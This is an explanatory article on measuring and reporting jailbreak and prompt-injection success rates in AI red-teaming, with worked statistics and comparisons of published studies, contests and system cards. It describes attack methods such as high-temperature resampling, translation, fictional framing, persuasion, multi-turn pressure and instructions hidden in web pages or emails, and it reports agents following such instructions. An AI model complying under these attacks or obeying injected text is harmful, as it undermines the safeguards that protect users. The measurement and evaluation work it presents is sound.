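# How to report and read rare jailbreak and misuse rates from AI red-teaming

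## What a reported rate counts

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. In artificial intelligence, the target is usually a large language model, a program that writes text in reply to a written request, called a prompt. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as help with a fraud or a weapon. A jailbreak is an input, or a way of changing an input, that gets the model to comply anyway. Red-teaming began as a search for examples of failures. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers increasingly also use it to produce numbers, which they cite as evidence that one model is safer than another or that a fix has worked.

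Developers often report small numbers, such as 1% of attacks succeeding, a handful of test runs ending badly, or a fraction of a per cent of users asking for something dangerous. Small percentages are easy to misread because the same figure can describe quite different situations, depending on what the developer counted and what it divided the count by.

### Attempts, goals and judges

The basic unit is the attempt, or trial, which is one try at eliciting a behaviour and yields one output to judge. Each attempt is aimed at a goal, the harmful request that the attacker wants fulfilled, such as a request to build a phishing website. One goal can take many attempts, since an attacker who meets a refusal may reword the request or send it again. A judge decides whether each output counts as a success. The judge may be a person, a rule that looks for certain phrases, or another language model following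 written instructions.

The attack success rate (ASR) can be the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful, but in jailbreak studies it is more often the share of goals achieved, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out. Studies also differ in how many attempts they allow for each goal. Suppose a team tries 100 goals 50 times each and gets exactly one success on each of 20 goals. It has achieved 20% of its goals, but only 0.4% of its attempts succeeded. The team could report either figure as "the attack success rate". Writing ASR@k for the share of goals achieved at least once within k attempts avoids this ambiguity. The team's ASR@50 is 20%, and its ASR@1, the rate with a single attempt per goal, is probably far lower.

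A reported rate is also only an estimate of a real-world quantity, called the estimand. Two teams can publish the same kind of percentage to estimate different quantities. One may want to know how often an ordinary request produces a harmful answer, and the other whether a patient attacker will eventually get one.

### Why the same prompt gets different answers

The number of attempts matters because a language model can reply differently to the same prompt each time. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most likely token, and a number called the random seed fixes the sequence of draws. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token,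 but the output can still vary between runs. This is because graphics processors can round the same calculation slightly differently each time, and a tiny difference can change which of two nearly equally probable tokens ranks first.

To measure how much this affects refusals, Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four fairly small open-weight models. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, and a judge model labeled each answer as a refusal, partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got answers with different labels. At temperature zero the share was 5% to 12%, although Larsen attributes part of that to the judge's inconsistency. The requests had no jailbreak added, so the study provides little evidence about how attacks behave, but it shows that a single answer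 can misrepresent how a model responds to a prompt.

A useful measure for each prompt is its elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled output to that prompt shows the behaviour. A single attempt gives only a yes or a no, so it cannot distinguish a prompt that always works from one that works one time in 100 and happened to work this time.

### Patients or occasions

Doctors face a version of the same problem. *Simple tools for understanding risks* (Gigerenzer and Edwards, *BMJ*, 2003) describes a psychiatrist who prescribed fluoxetine (Prozac) to mildly depressed patients and used to warn them of a "30% to 50% chance of developing a sexual problem". The warning made them anxious. He later told patients instead that of every 10 people who take the drug, three to five experience a sexual problem, and these patients worried less. He realised only then that he had never checked what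 people understood by the original warning. Many had assumed that something would go wrong in 30% to 50% of their own sexual encounters.

The psychiatrist meant a percentage of patients, but the patients understood it as a percentage of occasions. Gigerenzer and Edwards call the thing counted the reference class and argue that a bare percentage about a single event always leaves it unspecified. A 30% chance of rain tomorrow can mean rain over 30% of the area, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow.

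The two readings of the Prozac warning correspond to two quantities that recur in measurements of AI misbehaviour. A trait frequency is the share of a population, such as patients, prompts, attacks, users or models, that has a stated disposition. An event probability is the chance that something happens at least once in a stated number of trials. The psychiatrist was giving a trait frequency, but his patients heard an event probability, with one encounter as the trial.

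The difference grows with the number of encounters. If four patients in 10 are susceptible, the other six stay free of trouble however many encounters they have. If instead every patient has an independent 40% risk at each encounter, more than 99% of patients will have trouble at least once in ten encounters. The psychiatrist's improved wording rules out this second interpretation, but it leaves out how often the three to five affected patients have the problem. A trait frequency needs a definition of the trait. For a prompt, that usually means a threshold, such as whether "vulnerable" means that the prompt works every time, half the time, or once in 20 tries.

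### Two models with the same 1%

Two hypothetical models receive a large set of harmful prompts, each stating one goal, and a judge that never errs scores the responses. Against model A, 1 prompt in 100 always succeeds and the other 99 never do. Against model B, every prompt succeeds on 1 attempt in 100.

A tester who sends each prompt once will find about 1% success in both. Now let the tester send each prompt 100 times and count the prompts that succeed at least once. Model A still shows 1%, since the bad prompts had already succeeded on the first attempt and the rest never will. For model B the calculation runs through the failures. If a prompt's elicitation probability is p, one attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

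1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.01, Model B has an ASR@1 of 1% and an ASR@100 of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

A prompt that succeeds on 1% of attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The average is one success per 100 attempts, but some prompts succeed two or three times and about 37% never succeed. The chance is roughly 63% for any small per-attempt probability p when the number of attempts is 1/p, so a one-in-a-million failure has a 63% chance of appearing within a million attempts. This matters in practice because a test may cover thousands of outputs, while a deployed model may handle billions of queries a day. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary by the AI developer Anthropic of its own research, starts from this difference in scale, and the research bases its forecasts on per-prompt probabilities.

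A model with an ASR@1 of 1% cannot have an ASR@100 below model A's 1% or above model B's 63%. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k rises steeply at first and then flattens, so for a given ASR@1, ASR@100 is highest when all prompts have the same elicitation probability and lowest when the probability is concentrated on as few prompts as possible. Model C falls between these extremes. One in 10 of its prompts has an elicitation probability of 10%, and the others never succeed.

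| Attempts per prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1% | over 99.9% | 10% |

The first row cannot distinguish the models because a test with one attempt per prompt measures only total variance, which is the same for both. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits this total into data variance, which comes from differences between questions, and prediction variance, which comes from different answers to the same question. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the total variance at a 1% success rate is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. In model A, all of it is data variance, because results vary between prompts but not between attempts at the same prompt. In model B, all of it is prediction variance.

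A count of incidents in use would not distinguish the models either. Over a million queries with prompts drawn at random, each model produces about 10,000 failures, but the models differ in how those failures are spread across prompts. Suppose the million queries consist of 10,000 distinct prompts that users send 100 times each. About 100 of those prompts fail every time in model A, while about 6,300 fail at least once in model B, most of them only once or twice.

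### What the difference changes

An attacker with one particular goal learns on the first attempt whether a prompt works against model A. Resending it doesn't change the result, and for 99 prompts in 100 the attacker has to find a different one. Against model B, the attacker can keep resending the same prompt without any special skill, and half of all prompts succeed within 69 attempts. But an attacker who would accept any harmful output, and who sends 100 different prompts drawn at random once each, has a 63% chance of at least one success against either model.

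Model A is much easier to patch because its failures reproduce on demand. The developer can collect the bad prompts, look for what they have in common, change the model or add a filter, and confirm the repair by sending the same prompts again. In model B, a prompt that failed once will look fine in about 99 of 100 retries even if nothing has been repaired. A list of failing prompts is of little use because the next round of testing will produce a different list. The developer has to lower the elicitation probability across all prompts or limit how often a user can retry. A tenfold reduction, to p = 0.001, lowers ASR@100 from 63% to under 10%, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts still has a 63% chance of success.

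A tester has to decide how to divide a fixed number of attempts between new prompts and repeats. New prompts give better coverage of model A, where repeats add nothing, but repeats are needed to expose model B. A tester who doesn't know which model they have can first send 1,000 prompts once each, and about 10 will succeed in either case. Resending those 10 prompts 10 times each then takes only 100 more attempts. Model A will give 100 successes out of 100, and model B about one.

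Real models fall between the extremes. Larsen looked most closely at one of the four models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with a second judge model. Of the 876 prompts, 68% drew the same label in all 20 samples, while for 14.3% fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed. When Larsen sorted the prompts by topic using keywords, 89% of the 112 copyright requests fell into that unstable group, but none of the 15 self-harm requests did. An overall compliance rate for such a model averages over topics where it is consistent and topics where its behavior is close to a coin toss. The reliability of a single sample also depends on temperature. For the same model, one sample matched the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1.

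The same pattern appears in ordinary ability tests. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two reasoning tasks on which a group of language models averaged roughly 83%. The models were more consistent on each question, and the questions differed more from each other, in word problems about simple tables than in judging whether logical statements are valid. The first task is closer to model A and the second to model B, but the average doesn't show this difference.

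Testers need to sample the same prompts many times to estimate how often a prompt fails under repetition, but an operator who only wants to know how many incidents to expect from a million assorted queries is better served by testing many prompts a few times each. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, calls these approaches depth and breadth. In a calibration run with 100 samples per prompt at each temperature, an average of about 5.5% of responses failed at temperature zero and 7.6% at temperature 1. Broadwater argues that shallow testing substantially underestimates the risk in operation, and some researchers conclude that testers should put more effort into repeats. Shallow testing does underestimate the chance that a given prompt will ever fail, which can only grow with the number of attempts. However, one sample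 per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate per response, as models A and B show.

### A confidence interval for a small count

Even with a clear estimand, a small count gives only a rough estimate of the underlying rate. Suppose a tester draws 200 prompts at random, sends each once, and records 2 successes. The observed rate is 1%, but another 200 prompts might well have given no successes, or five. A binomial confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of rates. The binomial distribution describes the number of successes in a fixed number of independent yes-or-no trials with the same chance of success.

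The textbook confidence interval, the Wald interval, is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of trials, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. For 2 successes in 200 trials, this gives −0.4% to 2.4%, but a success rate can't be negative. The formula estimates the margin from the observed rate, and that estimate is poor near zero. With no successes, the margin is zero, so the interval wrongly implies that the true rate is certain to be 0%.

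The Wilson interval repairs this. It collects every candidate rate for which the observed result would lie within 1.96 standard errors, and it computes the standard error from the candidate rate instead of the observed one. With z = 1.96 its limits are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If a tester records 2 successes in 200 attempts, the observed rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 3.6%. The result is therefore compatible with true rates that differ by a factor of more than ten. With 100 successes in 10,000 attempts, the observed rate is still 1%, but the interval runs only from 0.8% to 1.2%.

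A third method, the Clopper–Pearson or "exact" interval, gives 0.1% to 3.6% for the same 2 in 200. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this interval guarantees at least the stated level of confidence but is wider than necessary. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, compared the methods by simulating tens of thousands of small evaluations with known true rates. At 100 questions, 95% Wald-type intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, while the Wilson interval performed well. They recommend Wilson or a Bayesian equivalent for single proportions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses Wilson for yes-or-no outcomes, after tests on synthetic and real evaluation data.

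The "95%" means that if testers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying between 0.3% and 3.6%, which Bowyer and colleagues describe as a common misreading. The interval also doesn't help to tell model A from model B, since 2 successes in 200 single attempts give the same limits for both.

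The calculation also assumes a known sampling process, so that the prompts represent some wider population, and red-teaming often breaks this assumption. NIST separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the broader universe of similar questions. The uncertainty differs between them. If the only target is this list of 200 prompts, model A has no uncertainty left, because a rerun will give the same 2 successes, while model B might give none next time and four the time after. If the target is all prompts of this kind, both results are uncertain, and the binomial interval applies only if the tester drew the prompts at random. Red-teamers seldom do this, since they pick prompts they expect to work and adapt them as they go. Broadwater notes that results from such testing do not yield interpretable failure frequencies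 for a whole category or system. A test rate also may not carry over to live traffic, where users send a different mix of requests.

The trials must also be independent. Ten attempts on each of 20 prompts make 200 attempts, but against model A they give only 20 independent results, because all ten attempts on a prompt always have the same outcome. Trials that share a cause form a cluster, and an interval calculated as if they were independent is too narrow.

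Finally, the judge must be correct. If it marks 1% of harmless outputs as harmful (a 1% false-positive rate), a model that never produces anything harmful will still show a success rate of about 1%, and collecting more attempts will only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

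## One attempt or 392: comparing published attack success rates

In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues published a new jailbreak method and compared it with an established one on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. They reported an attack success rate of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for the established one, and concluded that theirs was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues found from the description of the experiment that the two rates measure different things.

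Huang and colleagues' method keeps the wording of the request fixed and varies sampling settings such as temperature. For each goal, they drew eight responses at each of 49 combinations of settings, 392 in all. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and a judge model decided whether it was a success. The rival method uses an automated search to alter the request. Huang and colleagues ran the search for 500 steps, then generated a single response to the last version of the request at fixed settings. The rival method's 0.31 is therefore an ASR@1. The 0.89 for Huang and colleagues' method is close to an ASR@392, because picking the response with a separate scoring model instead of the judge lowered the rate only modestly when Chouldechova and colleagues tried it.

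With 392 attempts, even a very weak attack will look strong. If each response to a request has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. A success rate of 89% could therefore mean that anywhere from 0.23% of all responses were harmful, if each achieved goal had exactly one harmful response among its 392, to 89%, if every response to those goals was harmful. The rival's 31% lies within this range, so the published figures can't show which method does better on a single response. They also can't show how many goals the rival would reach with 392 responses. Chouldechova and her co-authors suggest that a fairer test would judge responses to 392 of the 500 versions of the request that the search produced along the way.

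### What a fair comparison needs

Chouldechova and colleagues liken the mistake to a medical study that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one. Adding patients would not fix the study, because it would only estimate two different quantities more precisely. Similarly, narrow confidence intervals around 0.89 and 0.31 would not make the two rates comparable.

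What has to match is the estimand, and they propose to define it with a probabilistic threat model, which has three parts. The success criterion settles, for any response, whether it counts as undesirable behavior. The goal distribution describes which harmful requests an attacker might make and how likely each one is. The conditions cover what the attacker knows, what resources the attacker has, and how the target system is set up. A rule for combining attempts completes the definition. With one response R per goal, the estimand is

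P[s(R) = 1]

where s is the success criterion, which equals 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The probability covers both the choice of goal and the randomness of the response. With k responses per goal, any of which may succeed, it becomes

P[max(s(R₁), …, s(R_k)) = 1]

A comparison then needs both conceptual coherence and measurement validity. It is coherent if comparing the two estimands makes sense for the claim in question, and valid if the actual test, with its particular prompts and judge, measures those estimands accurately. Huang and colleagues' comparison isn't coherent, so it would mislead even with a flawless judge and perfectly representative prompts. A precise definition isn't enough either. Chouldechova and her co-authors point out that a tester could define undesirable behavior as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it without error.

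Readers often can't tell whether two success rates measure the same thing, because researchers use the same label for different calculations. Some use "Top-1" for the share of goals that at least one of several attacks achieves, while others use it for the success rate of the single best attack across all goals. Suppose three attacks each work on a different third of the goals. The Top-1 rate is 100% under the first definition and 33% under the second. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that many papers define their rates ambiguously and often leave the calculation out of the published code.

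### How far plain resampling goes

Huang and colleagues had also claimed that some sampling settings make a model more vulnerable. To check this, Chouldechova and colleagues tested the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat on the same 100 requests. They drew 49 responses to every request at each of 49 settings, or about 240,000 responses per model. The one-attempt success rate stayed near 0.2 across the settings, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature.

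Both results can hold because the spread of the per-prompt probabilities changed while their average did not. At higher temperatures, the elicitation probability fell for many requests but rose from practically zero to slightly above zero for others. Suppose that at a low temperature 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do. The one-attempt rate and the best-of-49 rate are both 20%. At a higher temperature, the first 20 requests succeed 92% of the time and the other 80 succeed 2% of the time. The one-attempt rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is now about 70%. In cases like this, a higher temperature helps an attacker who resamples many times but not one who gets a single try.

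Some elaborate jailbreaks may owe much of their success to resampling. In 2024, Junjie Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, allowing roughly 50 attempts per request, but they tried each unmodified request only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests, without a jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at temperature 2.0, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of the 17 methods had a published success rate of 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%.

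The 0.83 and the 0.88 can't be compared directly because the two teams used different judges, and a change of judge alone can change a jailbreak rate substantially. Chouldechova and her co-authors expect the judges to agree on most responses, but they did not test this. The 0.83 also has sampling error, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 0.76 to 0.88 for 160 requests. Even so, the result puts the burden of proof on anyone who publishes a new jailbreak with a best-of-k rate. Chouldechova and her co-authors recommend that such studies first show an improvement over plain resampling with the same number of attempts. An attacker can copy the experiment only where the service lets users set the temperature that high.

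### Test prompts that broke no policy

Chu and colleagues wrote the 160 requests, ten for each of 16 categories of forbidden use drawn from the policies of five large providers. Even with no jailbreak and only one attempt, the models complied with 31% to 52% of the requests, and in a few categories with 80% to 94%. Those rates could mean that the models were very unsafe, or that many of the requests were harmless.

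Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless. One "adult content" request asks for an explanation of how adult websites' paid subscriptions work, which no reasonable reading of a provider's policy forbids. In the political category, they checked all ten requests against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering would clearly break the policy in one case, arguably in seven, and clearly not in two. Several of the requests only ask whether the model can do something forbidden, and answering "yes" is not the forbidden act. Llama 3, the model whose sample answers they examined, refused the one request that it would clearly have broken the policy to answer.

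Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks on two OpenAI models succeeded most often in the political activity category, at over 80%. That finding lacks measurement validity because the test requests don't represent the behavior that the policy prohibits. The 0.83 and the 0.88 have the same weakness because they come from the same set of requests. They measure how often Llama 2 can be made to comply with these requests, only some of which are harmful.

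Success rates would be hard to compare between categories even if the requests were better written, because nobody has calibrated the requests so that those about crime are as hard to get past a model as those about adult content. A higher success rate in one category may only mean that its requests were easier.

### Single prompts against conversations

More recent studies often report more than one kind of rate, which helps, but readers still need to compare rates of the same kind. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study from Cisco, tested 15 closed models in two ways. In the single-turn test, each model gave one response to each of the same 2,006 adversarial prompts. In the multi-turn test, the attacker held a conversation with the model and could adapt to its replies. The team tested the models directly, without the filters and system prompts that a finished product may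 add.

The order of the models changed considerably between the two tests, as five of the 15 show.

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |

Nova 2 Lite has the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models, but a buyer who looked only at the single-turn column would prefer GPT-5.4 by a wide margin. Conley and Chang conclude that single-turn results do not reliably predict how well a model resists attacks over a conversation. They recommend that developers publish both rates and that deployers review any model where the two differ by more than 15 percentage points, as they do for eight of the 15 models.

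The study's subtitle refers to models that "collapse under iterative pressure", which fits Gemini 3 Pro but not the three Amazon models, whose rates fell by 26 to 35 points. Extra attempts at the same goals could not have caused that fall, because a best-of-k rate never goes down as k grows. The two tests must therefore differ in more than persistence, and the method description supports this. The team chose prompts partly for their high success rates, and it divided successes by the number of prompts in one test and by the number of attacks in the other. Each column compares the 15 models with one another reasonably well, but subtracting one column from the other mixes the effect of conversation with the effect of a different set of attacks.

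Multi-turn success rates also depend on whether they are calculated per attack or per conversation. Conley and Chang counted 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, an average of nearly five per conversation. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rate of 11.2% per attack corresponds to about 52 successful attacks in roughly 97 conversations. The attacker succeeded in more than half of those conversations if each success came in a different one, but perhaps in only about a tenth if the successes clustered in a few. Readers who want to know how often a persistent attacker succeeds need the rate per conversation.

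One result shows the effect of changing a single condition of the threat model. xAI offers Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode on or off, and the same multi-turn test had an attack success rate of 88.3% with reasoning off and 43.5% with it on. A published rate for "Grok 4.1 Fast" would be hard to interpret if the report didn't specify the mode.

### Success within 15 attacks

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public tracker in December 2026 that compares models on 17 measures, including resistance to prompt injection. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) will read while working for a user. The attack succeeds if the agent follows the hidden instructions.

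According to iAfrica, a technology news site, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* adds that these were 15 different attacks, so the rates are a form of ASR@15 that uses a new attack each time instead of repeating the same one. Another news report, Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, gives the same figures as attack success rates without mentioning the 15 attacks.

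That omission changes how large the gap between the models appears. With 15 attacks allowed, Nemotron's rate is about 41 times Argon's. If each attack had the same independent chance of success, the rates per attack would be about 0.16% for Argon and 17% for Nemotron, a ratio of more than 100. If extra attacks added nothing, as with the hypothetical model A, the ratio would stay at 41. The ranking of these two models is hardly in doubt, but "41 times safer" would describe only their rates with 15 attacks allowed.

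Public contests produce much lower rates because they usually count individual attempts. Gray Swan (2025) recorded 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%, in a contest it ran with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* describes results from Gray Swan's contests both as a 100% attack success rate and as one violation in every 25 chats. Both can be true if 100% is the share of targets that somebody broke at least once. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyzed a later contest on prompt injection, in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

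A contest's success rate per attempt differs from an ordinary ASR@1 because participants invent attacks, adapt them and discard the ones that fail. The count therefore includes a lot of trial and error by people who may have succeeded in the end. NIST, whose AI center worked on the same research, values contests because participants compete to develop new attacks. Contests are therefore a good way to find out whether determined people can break a model. But the share of attempts that worked depends heavily on how long participants kept trying and how often they moved on after a success.

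### Attempts and safeguards in system cards

Developers publish attack success rates for their models in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model and describe its tests and safeguards. To compare two rates, a reader has to know how many attempts the attacker had, whether the attacker could adapt, and whether the product's safeguards were on.

According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that prompt injections in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on and safeguards off, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A headline could accurately give 0%, 17.8%, 57.1% or 78.6% as the model's attack success rate.

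The one-attempt rate is not enough to predict the 200-attempt rate. If every scenario had the same 17.8% chance of success per attempt, the attacker would have passed the 200-attempt rate of 78.6% by the eighth attempt. Some scenarios must be much harder than others, so extrapolating from few attempts to many requires a model of how difficulty varies.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single underlying model that the company releases with two levels of safeguards, so a rate measured on one product may not hold for the other. Anthropic also tests single-turn requests, multi-turn conversations and adaptive attackers separately, so even two rates from the same card may not be comparable.

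OpenAI has reported some results as refusal rates. *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 post, states that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak evaluations, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If every request that the model did not refuse counts as a successful attack, the attack success rates are 8.5% and 41%. The sentence with these figures doesn't give the number of attempts per request. The figures appear in a passage about training the model itself to refuse, which OpenAI treats as a separate layer from the classifiers that screen traffic, so the rate for the complete product could be lower. Comparing two models on one company's test set makes more sense than comparing companies, but the result still depends on whether testers developed the jailbreaks against the older model, because attacks tuned to one model often work less well on another.

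The next release did not keep all of this improvement. OpenAI adjusted GPT-6.2 Astra's refusal boundaries for high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance", according to the model's card as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The 91.5% was measured on the previous model, so a buyer can't assume it applies to the newer one.

Comparing rates across companies is harder still. VentureBeat put four developers' prompt-injection testing in a table and noted where each comparison fails. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 in four kinds of use, namely tools, coding, computer operation and browsing. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 only on the connectors that link it to outside services, and used known attacks. Google published no prompt-injection results for the Gemini 3 models. A model tested against known attacks may have a lower rate than an equally secure model tested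 against attackers who adapt, and a buyer can't infer anything about security from a missing rate.

Readers can easily lose track of how many attempts a success rate allows. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks in which one attempt against Claude succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6%, and 100 attempts 63%. It then gives rates of up to 92% for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, without saying in that sentence how many attempts those rates allow. A reader who compares 92% with 4.7% will think Claude is about 20 times harder to attack. But the 92%, as an upper figure, is probably the rate after 100 attempts, in which case the comparable figure for Claude is 63%. Claude still does better, but an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed against it more often than not.

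Claude Opus 4.5 has now appeared in three sets of measurements, with six different rates.

| Measured or reported by | Type of attack | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Prompt injection by contest participants | Attempts | 0.5% |
| Conley and Chang | Fixed single prompts | Prompts, one response each | 2.2% |
| The Decoder | Strong prompt injection | Success in 1 attempt | 4.7% |
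| Conley and Chang | Adaptive conversation | Attacks, several per conversation | 11.2% |
| The Decoder | Strong prompt injection | Success within 10 attempts | 33.6% |
| The Decoder | Strong prompt injection | Success within 100 attempts | 63% |

The highest rate is more than 100 times the lowest, and all six could be correct.

### When attackers can retry

Real attackers retry, so a test that stops after one response will underestimate what they can do. Conley and Chang make this argument for testing in conversation, and it applies equally to resampling. A best-of-k rate is a legitimate way to measure whether an attacker with k attempts will succeed, provided that the tester states k. Chouldechova and colleagues don't dispute this. They object to comparing rates when k differs or can't be determined.

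Huang and colleagues could also defend their original comparison on the basis of computing time. The rival method's single response came after a 500-step search, which also takes computing time. A comparison could reasonably give both methods the same computing time instead of the same number of responses. The estimand would then be the share of goals that an attacker can achieve in a given amount of computing time, and the researchers would have to measure and report how much each method used.

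The right k depends on the attacker's situation. Someone who plants instructions on a popular web page gets another attempt each time an agent reads it, so thousands of attempts may be realistic. Someone who types harmful requests into a chat service may have far fewer attempts before the provider notices. OpenAI, for example, handles accounts it considers higher risk more cautiously, which would make later attempts less likely to succeed than the first.

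A best-of-392 rate counts an attack as successful if any of the 392 responses is harmful, but the attacker also has to recognize that response. This is easy with a phishing email, which the attacker can read and judge. It is much harder with technical instructions that the attacker lacks the knowledge to check, so one correct answer among hundreds of wrong ones may be of little use.

The ranking of two methods may hold only for the k at which they were compared, even if that k is stated and realistic. Suppose one jailbreak always works on 30% of goals and never on the rest, while another has a 1% chance per attempt on every goal. On average, the first succeeds on more goals with up to 35 attempts per goal, and the second succeeds on more after that. Publishing rates at several values of k, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.6, lets readers find the rate for the attacker they are worried about.

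## 96% or 2.7%: how the judge changes a jailbreak rate

Two studies that allow the same number of attempts against the same model can still report very different success rates if they use different judges. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports results for eight attacks on three small open-weight models, Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B. Every attack used the same 50 harmful requests, which gives 150 pairs of request and model per attack. One attack, which translates the request into a less common language, had a success rate of 96.0% with one judge and 2.7% with another.

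The team used three judges. The first, keyword matching, counts a response as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals. The second, a classifier that Huang and colleagues had trained for their 2023 study, gives each response a risk score. The third was Qwen3 30B, a general language model that followed the written instructions of StrongREJECT, a published grading scheme. Under that scheme, a refusal scores zero, and any other response earns points for being specific and convincing. The table gives the share of the 150 pairs that each judge counted as successes.

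| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The translation attack ranks first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and the classifier, but last under the model judge. No judge is the strictest for every attack, since the classifier found no successes for the fictional scenario and the model judge found 56.

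When Nguyen and colleagues read Vicuna's responses to the translation attack, they found that 31 of 50 just translated the request back into English. The model probably processed the prompt as a translation task. These responses contain no refusal phrase, so keyword matching counts them as jailbreaks.

That explains much of the 96%, but it doesn't show that 2.7% is the true rate, because the team did not check any of the judges against independent human labels. The designers of StrongREJECT had tested their own judge, but Nguyen and colleagues ran its instructions on a different model, so the earlier test doesn't validate their version. When an attack produced several responses, keyword matching counted it as a success if any one of them lacked a refusal phrase, while the classifier saw only the response that a separate scoring model had picked. Qwen3 30B also helped to construct two of the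 attacks, including the persuasion attack that it then ranked first. The team ran the experiment once and claims no statistical significance.

Researchers still use keyword matching because it is free and instant. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses it as the main measure for about 215,000 responses, though it also reports a model judge's results. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) found that a refusal-phrase rule had a false-positive rate of 23% on a set of 100 prompts and responses, about half of them jailbreaks. If the model judge was right that only four of the translation attack's responses were jailbreaks, keyword matching had a far higher false-positive rate there, wrongly counting at least 140 of the 146 failures as jailbreaks, or 96%. A judge's false-positive rate therefore depends on the outputs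 it judges.

### From the true rate to the measured rate

Two error rates determine how far a measured rate departs from the true one. The true-positive rate (TPR), also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless outputs that it flags, and specificity is 1 − FPR. If α is the true rate, harmful outputs contribute TPR × α to the measured rate. Harmless outputs make up the remaining 1 − α and contribute FPR × (1 − α). Together they give

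expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

When harmful outputs are rare, nearly all of the measured rate comes from false positives. Suppose a model produces 100,000 outputs with a true rate of 0.1%, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. The judge flags 90 of the 100 harmful outputs and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The measured rate is 1,089 in 100,000, or about 1.1%, which is eleven times the true rate. Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged outputs, about 8%, are harmful.

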